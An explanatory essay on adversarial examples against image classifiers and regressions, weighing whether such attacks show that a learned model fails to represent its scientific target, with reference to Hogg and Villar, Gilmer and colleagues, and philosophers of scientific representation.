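# Does adversarial vulnerability show that a learned model fails to represent its target?

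## Adversarial examples and two ways of reading them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Adversarial examples became widely known in 2013, when, according to Communications of the ACM, Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google imperceptibly changed the pixels of a photograph of a yellow school bus, and a neural network classified the result as an ostrich. Engineers who build products on such models have mostly treated the discovery as an oddity, or as a security flaw in something that otherwise works. Some scientists consider it more serious. The astrophysicist David Hogg has argued that in much of natural science a successful attack discredits the model altogether, because it shows that the model is not doing what its users suppose. Both sides start from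 the same experiments but disagree about what a model has to do to count as a good one.

### Training, testing and attacking a model

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are fitted to data. A straight line fitted to a scatter of points is a learned model with two parameters. A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, can have billions. If the task is to name the object in a photograph, the input $x$ is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and the output is a probability for each possible answer. The label $y$ is the correct answer.

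Training means adjusting the model's parameters, written $\theta$, until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples. A cost function $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on one example. The cost is close to zero if the model puts nearly all its probability on the right label, and large if it puts nearly all of it elsewhere. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the cost would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. The training program moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the cost, then repeats this many times with more examples. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the network, which makes training large networks practical.

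A model with enough parameters can match its training examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Developers therefore test the model on data kept out of training. These held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a good score alone is a reason to expect good performance only on further inputs from that source, not on inputs from elsewhere, and especially not on inputs designed to make the model fail.

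The attacker's tool is the same gradient, pointed at a different set of numbers. In training, the examples stay fixed and the parameters move. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and works out how the cost changes with each number in the *input*. The simplest recipe comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who called it the fast gradient sign method:

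$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x J$ is the list of slopes of the cost with respect to the input numbers. The sign function replaces each slope with $+1$ or $-1$, according to its direction. Every colour value in the picture therefore moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, a small number, whichever way raises the cost. The attacker needs only one backpropagation step to find these directions.

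The picture that made the method famous shows a panda. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step of the method, it labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology review, reprints the image with these figures. $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the two photographs look the same.

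Goodfellow and colleagues used linear models to explain how such small changes can have such large effects. A linear model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every input with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. If the weights have average size $m$, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though each input moves by only $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same strength has less effect because the changes it makes to the total mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the attack shifts the total about 388 times as much as noise typically does. This is why a model can classify images correctly despite a good deal of random noise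 and still fail when a faint pattern is computed to mislead it.

Neural networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear pieces because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is enough for the same arithmetic to apply. They also demonstrated the effect in a linear model, a logistic regression with one weight per pixel, which distinguished handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An attack with $\epsilon$ at a quarter of the range from white to black raised the error rate to 99%. Changes of that size are visible, but the digits remain easy to read. Models simpler than deep networks can therefore be vulnerable too, so a scientist does not avoid the problem merely by choosing one.

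The problem remains open after more than a decade. In *Position*, a critique of their own field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe even robustness to small perturbations as "largely unsolved to this day". In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested networks on a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network classified 94.78% of test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker could shift each input number by up to 8/255 of its range. One of the most robust networks they studied still got 71.07% right under attack. The best defence so far is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right labels for the attacked examples. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), however, this method scales poorly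 to large models, does not carry over from one kind of attack to another, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### The scientific reading

In his February 2022 blog post *epistemology and adversarial attacks*, Hogg wrote that machine learning in the natural sciences troubled him because a model's only standard of truth is its performance on a finite set of held-out data, whereas scientific theories are not judged that way. He used adversarial attacks as his example. Industry regards a successful attack as a "strange feature", but in his opinion it "completely invalidates" a method in many of the contexts where natural scientists would use it, since "the model isn't doing what we expect it to be doing".

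The post is one paragraph of notes and contains little more argument than this. Hogg does not say which contexts he means or explain why a failure on a contrived input should count against the model's answers on the inputs that scientists actually have. The full inference needs four premises, and a critic could dispute any of them. Still, the idea behind it has intuitive force. If a theory of gravity gave the right orbit for every known planet but a wildly wrong one for a planet displaced by a metre, physicists would say that it had gravity wrong and that its earlier successes must have some other explanation, not that the theory was fine but had a robustness problem.

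Hogg and Villar (2024) gave a fuller statement two years later in *Position*, which asks whether machine learning is good or bad for the natural sciences and answers that it is both. They define machine learning broadly, as any method whose capability increases substantially as it is given more data. This includes large linear regressions as well as deep networks, but not the ordinary fitting of a rigid physical model with a handful of parameters. They define natural science narrowly, as the study of the natural world with understanding as its primary aim, which excludes engineering questions such as where in Canada to look for uranium.

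One half of their central claim is about ontology, the set of things that exist as far as a discipline is concerned. In machine learning, they say, "only the data exist". They mean that practitioners care little about a model's internals. Practitioners accept that very different parameter settings can give the same predictions. They often stop training on purpose before it reaches the best fit, and they can replace a 23-layer network with a 42-layer one without analysing what the change means. But the predictions on held-out data have to be stable.

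The other half concerns epistemology, by which they mean the standard a discipline uses to judge something true or correct. In machine learning, that standard is performance on held-out data. They argue that adversarial attacks show that learned models do not do what people naively assume humans or scientific theories do in comparable circumstances, yet most practitioners do not conclude that the models are wrong. Instead, practitioners usually add attacked examples to the training data, which may reduce the vulnerability but keeps performance on data as the standard.

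Natural scientists, by contrast, mostly want to know about latent structure, meaning things that no instrument records directly but that a theory posits to explain what instruments do record. Examples are the interior of the Sun and the dark matter around the Milky Way. Hogg and Villar illustrate this with Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason, whose measurements established that the universe is expanding. They suggest that nobody would have thought the discovery important if the two had instead announced a neural network that predicted the Doppler shifts of held-out nebulae. The expansion mattered for what it revealed about the age and history of the universe. General relativity is their other good example. It explained a little anomalous data, but physicists accepted it quickly because it also resolved paradoxes in the older theory of gravity and fitted with emerging ideas about fields and geometry.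 Their third example, Kepler's ellipses, is weaker. They say that the Ptolemaic system had predicted the planets' positions equally well, but Kepler's tables were a marked improvement on earlier ones.

Hogg and Villar anticipate some resistance from machine learning researchers, who do test models on data from new sources, and some of whom try to work out what goes on inside them. But passing a test on new data is still passing a test on data, and the study of models' insides has not yet produced an agreed standard that a model must meet. At the end of the paper, Hogg and Villar wonder whether science might benefit from moving a little towards machine learning. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's and will presumably be replaced too, while the data remain. On that view, latent structure is the less durable part of science. They don't recommend the move, but anyone who makes it will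 find their original argument less compelling, because there is then less for a model to get wrong.

The 2024 paper also uses attacks for a narrower purpose than the post did. It cites them as evidence of what machine-learning researchers will tolerate and as a reason for extra checks in some applications, while finding many legitimate scientific uses for learned models. Only the post concluded that any successful attack invalidates the method.

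### The industrial reading

Most people who deploy learned models, such as spam filters or driver-assistance systems, want to know how often the model will fail in use and how serious the failures will be. They aren't defending a theory of nature, so they can reasonably be unconcerned by the adversarial panda image.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the best case for being unmoved by adversarial examples. It asks what real security problem the research on small perturbations was supposed to solve. Security engineers begin with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Nearly all the research papers assumed an attacker who is given a random ordinary input and may change each part of it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers are restricted in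 this way and could not find a compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright detector, but he can crop the picture or film a television screen because his viewers will tolerate it. A spammer writes his message from scratch, so he has no original to stay close to.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) discusses a threat that papers on attacks often warned about, in which a vandal makes subtle changes to a stop sign and causes self-driving cars to misread it. Such an attack takes expertise and may not work on the car in question, while knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works every time. Signs also fall over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars must already cope with signs that the car fails to detect, and once they have, the subtle attack gives them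 little more to worry about.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing at all and simply submits ordinary inputs until one of them fails. Every model with a non-zero error rate is open to it. Since many defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, they make this cruder attack easier. Whether a defence is worth having then depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose that they account for a fraction $p$ of the inputs, and that a model has accuracy $a$ on ordinary inputs and $r$ on attacked ones. Its overall accuracy is

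$$(1-p)\,a + p\,r$$

and a defended model, with lower $a$ and higher $r$, comes out ahead only if $p$ is large enough. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the break-even point for a defended model was 7.1%. A company that expects fewer attacks than that, or attacks of some other kind, does better with the vulnerable model.

Later papers question how much adversarial attacks threaten deployed systems. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, who wrote "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022), could not identify a real-world attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that watch network traffic for intruders, likewise calls gradient attacks a powerful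 research tool but not much of a practical threat. An outsider has no access to such a system's gradients, can rarely query it, and cannot alter its measurements at will because they constrain one another. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that a deployed model is normally one component of a larger system, and that an attacker would have to defeat the whole system.

An attacker without gradients could still follow much the same strategy, though, by trying changes at random and keeping the ones that help, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. Companies respond to actual attacks by patching their systems, and Rando and colleagues note that they may update their deployed language models constantly as new attacks appear. This can be a sensible policy for a product even if no patch is ever final, but it has a poor record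 as a way of making models robust. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts how researchers defeated ten proposed detection methods, then seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference, then thirteen more that others had published between 2018 and 2020.

Taken on its own terms, the industrial reading seems to me-free of any obvious mistake.

 

It addresses whether a product is safe enough to use, and its strongest evidence is about who attackers are, what they can reach, and what they would rather do instead. None of that bears directly on Hogg's argument, which applies even where there are no attackers, as in astronomy. Hogg treats the attack as an experiment that shows how the model responds when its input changes in a known way, and the result does not depend on whether a real attacker would make that change.

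### Attacks as a diagnosis

The two readings do not divide engineers from scientists. In the 2014 Google paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a diagnosis nearly as severe as Hogg's. They wrote that classifiers that do excellently on test data "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label", and compared them to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data but collapses elsewhere. Ian Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 paper on threat models with Gilmer and others. The two papers are consistent, because Gilmer and colleagues criticise research on small perturbations only where it claims to improve security. They note that the early work had no security motive and accept that there are other good reasons to study the phenomenon.

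Machine-learning researchers have continued to use attacks in this way. Andrew Ilyas, then a doctoral student at MIT, told Communications of the ACM that his group's experiments pointed to "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models", because the networks relied on faint patterns that help to predict the label but that people ignore or cannot see. Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many independent directions the set extends in. Each of their small photographs consists of 3,072 numbers. By one measure, real photographs of a class vary in about 10 directions, whereas an ordinary network's set for the class extends in about 3,060. The network's set fills nearly the whole space of possible images, so almost any picture is close to one that the network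 confidently labels "cat", though most images in the set look like static. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, but even the most robust network's sets extended in about 250 directions. This correlation does not establish that the size of the set causes the vulnerability, and Salvatore and colleagues offer that explanation as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is about what the network has learned, and a held-out test would not have suggested it.

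Hogg and Villar describe themselves as both practitioners of machine learning and sceptics about it. So the same person can hold both readings, and apply one to a phone app and the other to a measurement of the Sun, because the two cases call for different standards. Someone who needs correct outputs on ordinary inputs can accept the whole 2014 diagnosis and keep the model, but anyone who wants to use the model to learn how the world works has to ask whether a model with that diagnosis is suitable for that purpose.

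## The argument, and what it means for a model to represent its target

Hogg gets from a successful attack to a verdict on the whole method in one sentence. Written out in full, the inference has four premises:

1. A model that represents its target responds to changes as the target would.
2. The attack found a change to which the model and the target respond differently.
3. That failure tells us about the model as a whole, and not only about the inputs where it happened.
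4. The scientific use needs a model that represents its target.

The target is whatever part of the world scientists use the model to learn about, such as the inside of a star or tomorrow's weather.

Premises 1 and 2 together show only that the model fails at some inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to an input $x$, and $h(x)$ the truth about the target when the input is $x$. An attack that moves the input from $x$ to $x'$ exposes a failure if the change from $f(x)$ to $f(x')$ differs from the change from $h(x)$ to $h(x')$ by more than the user can tolerate. With the panda, $f$ changes while $h$ stays the same. To establish such a failure, one needs to know only how the target would respond to that one change in input.

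Premise 3 extends the failure from the attacked input to the whole model, including the inputs it answered correctly. Premise 4 then moves from this claim about the model to a conclusion about its use. Without premise 4, a network could completely misrepresent pandas and still be suitable for sorting holiday photographs.

A stricter reading of premise 1 would make premise 3 unnecessary. If a model represents its target only when it responds correctly to *every* change, a single counterexample shows that it doesn't represent its target. But hardly any scientific model would pass that test, and those that fail include some that nobody wants to give up.

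### A pendulum formula under attack

The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing out and back, is

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

where $L$ is the pendulum's length and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The derivation contains a shortcut. Gravity pulls the pendulum back towards the middle with a force proportional to $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is its angle from the vertical, and the derivation replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ itself. In radians the two are nearly equal for small angles. With that replacement, the period does not depend on how wide the swing is. In a real pendulum the pull at large angles is weaker than the shortcut assumes, so wide swings take longer. If $\theta_0$ is the largest angle that the pendulum reaches, the true period (ignoring friction) is approximately

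$$T \approx 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}\,\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

with further terms that matter only for wide swings. The true period exceeds the textbook one by about 0.2% at 10 degrees, 1.7% at 30 degrees and 18% at 90 degrees.

An adversary could attack the formula by widening the swing from 10 degrees to 90. The predicted period would stay the same, but the real one would grow by almost a fifth. Premise 2 is therefore true of the formula, and on the strict reading of premise 1, the formula does not represent pendulums. Physicists would reject that conclusion, and a clockmaker whose pendulums swing through a few degrees would keep using the formula.

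The argument does not count against the formula, because premise 3 is false of it. We can infer little about the formula's answers at 5 degrees from its failure at 90 degrees. The error comes only from replacing the sine, and it shrinks with the square of the angle, so we can work out in advance where the formula is safe to use.

The pendulum formula fails at the far end of a scale, whereas the altered panda lies within a rounding error of a photograph that the network classifies correctly. Nobody has a formula for where the network starts to fail. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for the network than for the pendulum formula, but it still needs support. The existence of a failure does not support it, since the pendulum formula fails too. Support would come from a reason to think that the failure and the successes have a common source, so that the model reaches its right answers by a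 route that has little to do with the target.

### Three conclusions of different strength

Someone might draw any of three conclusions from an attack on a model. The weakest is that the model is not computing exactly what its makers intended. A stronger one is that it misrepresents its target in some respect. The strongest is that it does not represent its target at all.

The weakest conclusion is that the model does not compute exactly what its makers intended. Ordinary testing can establish this without an attack, as when a regression has an average error of 1% on held-out data. An attack adds information about how large the errors are and where they occur.

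In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, Hogg and Villar (2024) discuss emulators, which are learned models that reproduce the results of computationally demanding simulations. They write that because emulators are open to attack, we know that an emulator is "not doing precisely what the physics-based simulation is doing". They infer from this that checking an emulator's results is especially important, but not that the emulator has the physics wrong, let alone that it represents nothing.

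Hogg's earlier phrase, "completely invalidates", is much stronger, even with his restriction to many contexts in natural science. Yet the reason *epistemology and adversarial attacks* gives for it, that the model isn't doing what we expect, amounts to the weakest conclusion if we take it literally. Closing this gap requires showing either that an attacked model represents nothing or that it misrepresents the target in the respect on which the science depends. The first is very hard to derive from any account of representation that philosophers still defend.

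### Similarity, structure and inference

Philosophers of science have asked for decades what makes one thing a scientific representation of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016, revised May 2026) lists several requirements for an answer, one of which is that any answer must allow for misrepresentation. For example, J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, with electrons sitting in a ball of positive charge, was wrong, but it had to be a model of atoms to be wrong about them.

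The oldest idea is that a model represents its target by being similar to it. Since any two things are similar in some way, the account has to specify that the similarity holds in relevant respects and to a relevant degree. If the response to small changes is one of those respects, an attacked network is too dissimilar from its target to represent it, which is the strongest conclusion Hogg could draw. But the same reasoning applies to every inaccurate model, so a standard objection is that the account cannot distinguish a bad representation from something that is not a representation. Hilary Putnam raised another objection by imagining an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, though the ant has not drawn him.

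Ronald Giere repaired the account by including the people who use the model. On his version, a scientist represents a target by hypothesizing that the model resembles it in certain respects, to a certain degree, for some purpose. If the hypothesis is false, the model misrepresents the target. What an attack shows therefore depends on what the scientist claimed. If an astronomer claims only that a network's outputs match expert labels for stars like those in the training catalogue, a contrived input doesn't count against her claim. The same input may refute her if she claims that the network has learned the physics connecting a star's light to its temperature.

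Structural accounts require a mapping between the model and its target rather than a similarity. They treat each as a set of objects with relations among them. The strictest kind of mapping is an isomorphism, which pairs every object on one side with exactly one on the other and preserves all the relations in question. A map of an underground railway can do this for stations and the connections between them, but not for distances.

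For a learned classifier, one natural choice is to treat the possible inputs as the objects and "belongs to the same class" as the relation. A single adversarial example then breaks the isomorphism, since the two panda photographs belong to one class in reality and to two in the model. The pendulum formula also fails this test, because it assigns the same period to every width of swing, whereas in reality different widths have different periods. If a model can represent its target through a looser mapping that preserves only some of the relations, the pendulum formula qualifies, but so do most attacked networks.

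A third approach starts from what people can do with a model. In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), Mauricio Suárez argued that similarity and isomorphism both fail as general theories of representation, and proposed two necessary conditions instead. Users must direct the model at the target, and the model must allow competent, informed people to draw specific inferences about it. An inference is specific only if people could not have drawn it equally well from an arbitrary sign. An engineer can learn about the Forth Rail Bridge from a diagram of it, but no one could learn about Edinburgh from the same diagram if it were adopted as the city's emblem.

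Suárez does not require the conclusions to be true. He gives the example of a photograph of himself waving a Union Jack at a parade for the Queen. A well-informed viewer might wrongly infer from it that he is British, but the photograph still represents him. He calls a representation "true" only if it licenses no inferences to false conclusions, and he remarks that most scientific representations are neither true nor accurate.

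By this standard, neither a network that labels a panda "gibbon" nor the pendulum formula is a true representation. To show that the network represents nothing, an attack would have to undermine one of the two conditions. It can't undermine the first, because that depends on the users. *Inference and Representation*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Suárez's 2024 book on the subject, explains that intended social use determines what a model is directed at. The second condition requires informative outputs, and a good score on held-out data is evidence of those. Hogg may be right that such a score is a poor standard of truth, but it is enough to reject the conclusion that the model has nothing to do with its target.

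### Deep networks as idealised models

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, applies these ideas to deep networks and uses adversarial examples as evidence. He first separates two meanings of "representation". Machine-learning researchers usually use the word for a pattern of activity inside a network that helps it do its task. Philosophers of science use it for a relation between a model and something in the world. Duede thinks readers mistake the first meaning for the second, and so come to believe that a network's inner workings depict the mechanisms of whatever it predicts.

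Duede argues that deep networks do represent in the philosophers' sense, because their input and output numbers stand for features of a target, such as a person's height in centimetres. It is harder to say how finely they represent it. Models at one end of the scale have parts that nearly all have a meaning in terms of the target. Duede's example is an ordinary linear regression, in which most of the variables correspond to something observed. Highly idealised models, at the other end, distort or omit most of the target's important features. A lattice gas model treats a fluid as points on a grid that change in discrete steps of time. It can reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that water is made of a grid.

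Duede claims that scientists have no good reason to place deep networks anywhere but at the idealised end. One of his cases is a network that predicts the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements. Its developers found that the first layer grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they had assumed what they needed to show, which is that the layers stand for chemical facts at all.

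Adversarial examples come into his argument at two points. The first concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. A map that highlights an eagle's beak, eyes and white head doesn't show that the network recognises eagles by those features. An attacker can leave them all looking exactly as they were and still make the network give a wildly wrong answer with great confidence, so the answer must depend at least partly on something other than what a person sees in the highlighted regions.

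Second, adversarial examples are a reason to doubt that information about the target passes intact from layer to layer, the way a photograph of a painting of an orchard preserves most of what the painting shows. For that to happen, inputs that are close together would have to stay reasonably close as the network transforms them, and in adversarial examples they seem not to.

These are arguments about what scientists are entitled to believe. Duede neither shows nor claims to show that no network contains a detailed picture of its target. His standard for representing a target at all is also very low. An untrained network with random weights would meet it, because its inputs and outputs mean the same things as a trained network's. By this standard, no attack could show that a network fails to represent its target, though it could be evidence about how badly the network represents it.

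"Idealised" may also be slightly too generous a term for the network. Physicists who replace $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ do it on purpose and can calculate the resulting error. Nobody chose a network's distortions, and nobody has a list of them. All good models misrepresent something, so misrepresentation doesn't make a model worthless. But that fact doesn't give the user of a network what the user of the pendulum formula has, which is a way to calculate the error.

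### Evidence for the link

Not everyone agrees that deep networks represent even in Duede's modest sense. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that generic networks, the off-the-shelf kind that scientists apply with little regard for theory, do not qualify as representations on either similarity or structural accounts. These accounts assume that modellers interpret parts of the model as standing for parts of the target, and nobody interprets generic networks this way. Users simply draw conclusions from the predictions. Suárez's account could be stretched to cover that use, but Kieval worries that it would then count almost any inference from one thing to another as representation.

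Kieval comes closer than Duede to the strongest conclusion, though he doesn't mention adversarial examples. He objects to how scientists build and use networks, and his objection would hold even if every network were perfectly robust. His remedy is to build constraints into the network. For example, the designers of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, built in the geometric constraint that the distance between two amino acids cannot exceed the sum of their distances from a third. Kieval thinks that constraints like this give scientists some justification, though not proof, for believing that a network has captured real structure in its target.

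Emily Sullivan focuses on evidence rather than representation. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that the main limit on understanding the world through a learned model is a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, not the difficulty of seeing how the model works inside. She calls this lack link uncertainty. According to Jensen's summary of her view in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), a learned model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how a phenomenon could come about, until scientists reduce link uncertainty. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan adds that the more harm a mistaken conclusion would do, the stronger the evidence must be.

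In 2023 she also defended the claim that learned models can represent their targets. According to Kieval, she compared them to toy models, the deliberately simple models that scientists use to study one mechanism at a time, and argued that such models can represent a target they barely resemble, provided that people interpret them correctly. For example, a photographic negative looks nothing like its subject, but someone who knows the rule for reading it can learn as much from it as from the print. Kieval objects that nobody knows the corresponding rule for deep networks.

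Sullivan's earlier point seems more useful here. On that view, an attack is one piece of evidence about the link between model and target, which scientists have to weigh against the rest. Dermatologists knew long before neural networks that the look of a mole bears on whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies photographs of moles starts out with some support for its link. If an attack then shows that the network's answers depend on patterns no dermatologist would connect with disease, that support weakens, because the network may not be using the features dermatologists know about. How much it weakens depends on what else is known. Sullivan and Hogg agree that predictive success is not enough by itself, but they differ over whether a single failed test could settle the matter.

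### What a failed test refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised a general difficulty about such tests in 1906. A theory predicts nothing by itself, so a scientist has to combine it with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and whatever else might interfere. Hogg and Villar similarly write that a successful theory in natural science usually combines a fundamental part with an auxiliary observation model, which explains how the things in the theory show up in the data. If $M$ is the theory and $A$ stands for the auxiliary assumptions, then a failed prediction shows that $M$ and $A$ are not both true, but logic alone doesn't determine which to give up.

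Astronomers met this problem twice with Newton's theory of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that no further planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's deviation the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist and they had to give up the theory instead.

The pendulum shows the problem on a smaller scale, and how to solve it. A student releases a one-metre pendulum from 30 degrees and measures a period of 2.041 seconds, where the formula gives 2.006. The formula may be wrong, but it would also give 2.041 seconds if the pendulum were really 103.5 centimetres long, so a student who trusts the formula will remeasure the length. She can test the two explanations by changing only the angle of release. If the length is wrong, the discrepancy will stay at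 1.7% at every angle. When she releases the pendulum from 5 degrees, the discrepancy falls to about 0.05%, which shows that the error is in the formula.

In an adversarial attack on a scientific model, the conjunction has at least three parts: the trained function, the preprocessing that turns raw data into its inputs, and an assumption about how the target would respond to the change. Any of them could be the source of the error. Suppose the preprocessing shrinks each photograph by keeping only every tenth pixel in each direction. An attacker who rewrites only the pixels that are kept, 1% of the total, can leave the full-size picture looking like a panda while the network receives a clean picture of a gibbon and correctly labels it "gibbon".

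A defender of the model cannot always justifiably blame something else, because the right division of blame depends on how well supported each part was beforehand. Suppose a scientist is 90% confident in the model and, independently, 60% confident in the auxiliary assumptions, and that the prediction is certain to succeed if both are right and to fail otherwise. After a failure, her confidence in the model should drop only to 78%, while her confidence in the assumptions should drop to 13%. If the starting figures are swapped, her confidence in the model should drop to 13%.

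In most attacks on photographs, the fault is more likely to lie with the model than with the preprocessing or the assumption that the target is unchanged. The preprocessing is usually a few lines of code that anyone can inspect, and anyone can see that the altered picture still shows a panda. The attack is then about as strong evidence against the network as a single test can provide. The assumption about the target is much harder to check when the input is a measurement. If someone adds a faint computed pattern to the spectrum of a star, nobody can tell by looking whether a star with that spectrum would still have the same temperature.

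## What counts as a successful attack on a scientific measurement

A spectrum records a star's brightness at many wavelengths, and astronomers use it to estimate the star's temperature, surface gravity and chemical composition. Suppose adding a faint pattern to a spectrum makes a learned model's temperature estimate jump by 300 degrees. Premise 2 holds only if the correct estimate would not have jumped too, and an astronomer needs some reason besides the spectrum's appearance to think it would not have.

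A second difficulty is deciding how large a change in the output counts as a failure. An image classifier has obviously failed when an attack moves it across the boundary from "panda" to "gibbon", but a regression, a model whose output is a number, has no such boundary. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018), an early paper on attacking regressions, notes that they have "no natural margin", so its attacks push the output as far as they can. But the output of any useful regression changes when its input changes, so a change alone doesn't show that the model has failed.

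### Hogg's three criteria

Hogg took up both problems in the autumn of 2019, with Soledad Villar and four students at New York University. In *finding adversarial examples* (2019), a post on his research blog, he complained that most attacks depended on their authors looking at the altered images and saying "yikes". He wanted a test that a computer could apply. One idea was to use the spectrograph's bandwidth. The instrument blurs light slightly across neighbouring wavelengths, so a pattern that varies from pixel to pixel faster than the blur allows can't have come from the star. He still had no definition by November, when he wrote *What's an adversarial attack against a regression?* (2019). He joked in that post that the standard for classifiers seemed to be whether the attack embarrassed the method's authors.

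He proposed a definition ten days later, in *my definition of an adversarial attack* (2019). Let $x$ be the spectrum, $f$ the regression and $u$ the change that the attacker adds. Let $v$ be the expected gradient, a list with one number per pixel giving how much the label should change if that pixel brightened slightly. An attack succeeds if it meets three criteria:

1. The change is small: $u \cdot u = Q$ for some small number $Q$, which fixes the length of $u$.
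2. The change is irrelevant: $u \cdot v = 0$, so $u$ is orthogonal to the expected gradient and the right answer should stay put.
3. The effect is large: $f(x+u)$ differs from $f(x)$ by much more than it would after a step of the same length in the direction of $v$.

The third criterion provides the missing boundary by comparing how the model responds to a change that shouldn't matter with how it responds to the change that should matter most.

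Hogg cautioned that the definition can be used only if the scientist knows $v$ independently of the regression under test. If she took $v$ from the fitted model itself, a small change orthogonal to $v$ would barely change the output, so no attack could succeed. For stellar spectra, she can get $v$ from physical models of stellar atmospheres, which predict the spectrum of a star with a given temperature and composition. Running one at two slightly different temperatures shows which wavelengths brighten or dim, and an astronomer can work back from that to how a temperature estimate should respond to each pixel. Hogg noted that in other problems scientists have no such expectation. The definition is therefore easiest to apply where theory is already good, but scientists in those areas depend least on a learned model to learn something new.

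An incomplete theory can also make an attack count as a success when the regression is right. Suppose the atmosphere model omits an absorption line whose depth does vary with temperature, and the regression has learned to use that line from real stars. According to the theory, changing the pixel at that line should make no difference, so the attack counts as a success if the regression's estimate changes. The criteria also detect only excessive sensitivity, so a model that ignores a change it should register can survive every such attack.

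### A spectrum with one informative pixel

A small example shows how the criteria work. A spectrum has 1,000 pixels, and its true label depends only on pixel 1, rising by the same amount as that pixel. The label has a standard deviation of 1 across the stars in the sample. Every pixel has independent noise with a typical size of 0.01, and the other 999 pixels contain only noise around a fixed level.

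A linear regression fitted to these data gives pixel 1 the correct weight of 1. It also gives each of the other 999 pixels a small stray weight, some positive and some negative, because in any finite training set their noise correlates slightly with the labels by chance. With 11,000 training stars, an ordinary least-squares fit would typically produce stray weights of about 0.01.

The stray weights barely increase the model's error on ordinary spectra. Noise in the 999 pixels mostly cancels, and the typical error it causes is $0.01 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{999}$, or about 0.003. Noise in pixel 1 causes an error of 0.01, which the correct formula would also have. The two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the model's typical error is 0.0105, about 5% larger than the correct formula's.

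An attacker now raises every pixel with a positive stray weight by 0.01, lowers every pixel with a negative one by the same amount, and leaves pixel 1 unchanged. No pixel moves by more than its usual noise, but every change shifts the output in the same direction, as in the linear models of Goodfellow and colleagues. The output shifts by $999 \times 0.01 \times 0.01$, or about 0.1, which is over 30 times the error that random noise in the same pixels causes.

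The attack meets the first criterion because the whole change has a length of $0.01 \times \sqrt{999}$, about 0.32, which is no more than the length of the noise already in the spectrum. It meets the second because it leaves the only relevant pixel unchanged. It fails the third because it shifts the output by less than a third as much as a step of the same length along the expected gradient, which would raise pixel 1, and therefore the output, by 0.32.

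With only 1,100 training stars, least squares would typically produce stray weights of about 0.1. The same attack then shifts the output by 1.0, about three times 0.32, so this model's output changes more in response to a meaningless pattern than to the one pixel that determines the answer. Whether a threefold difference counts as "much larger" is a matter of judgement.

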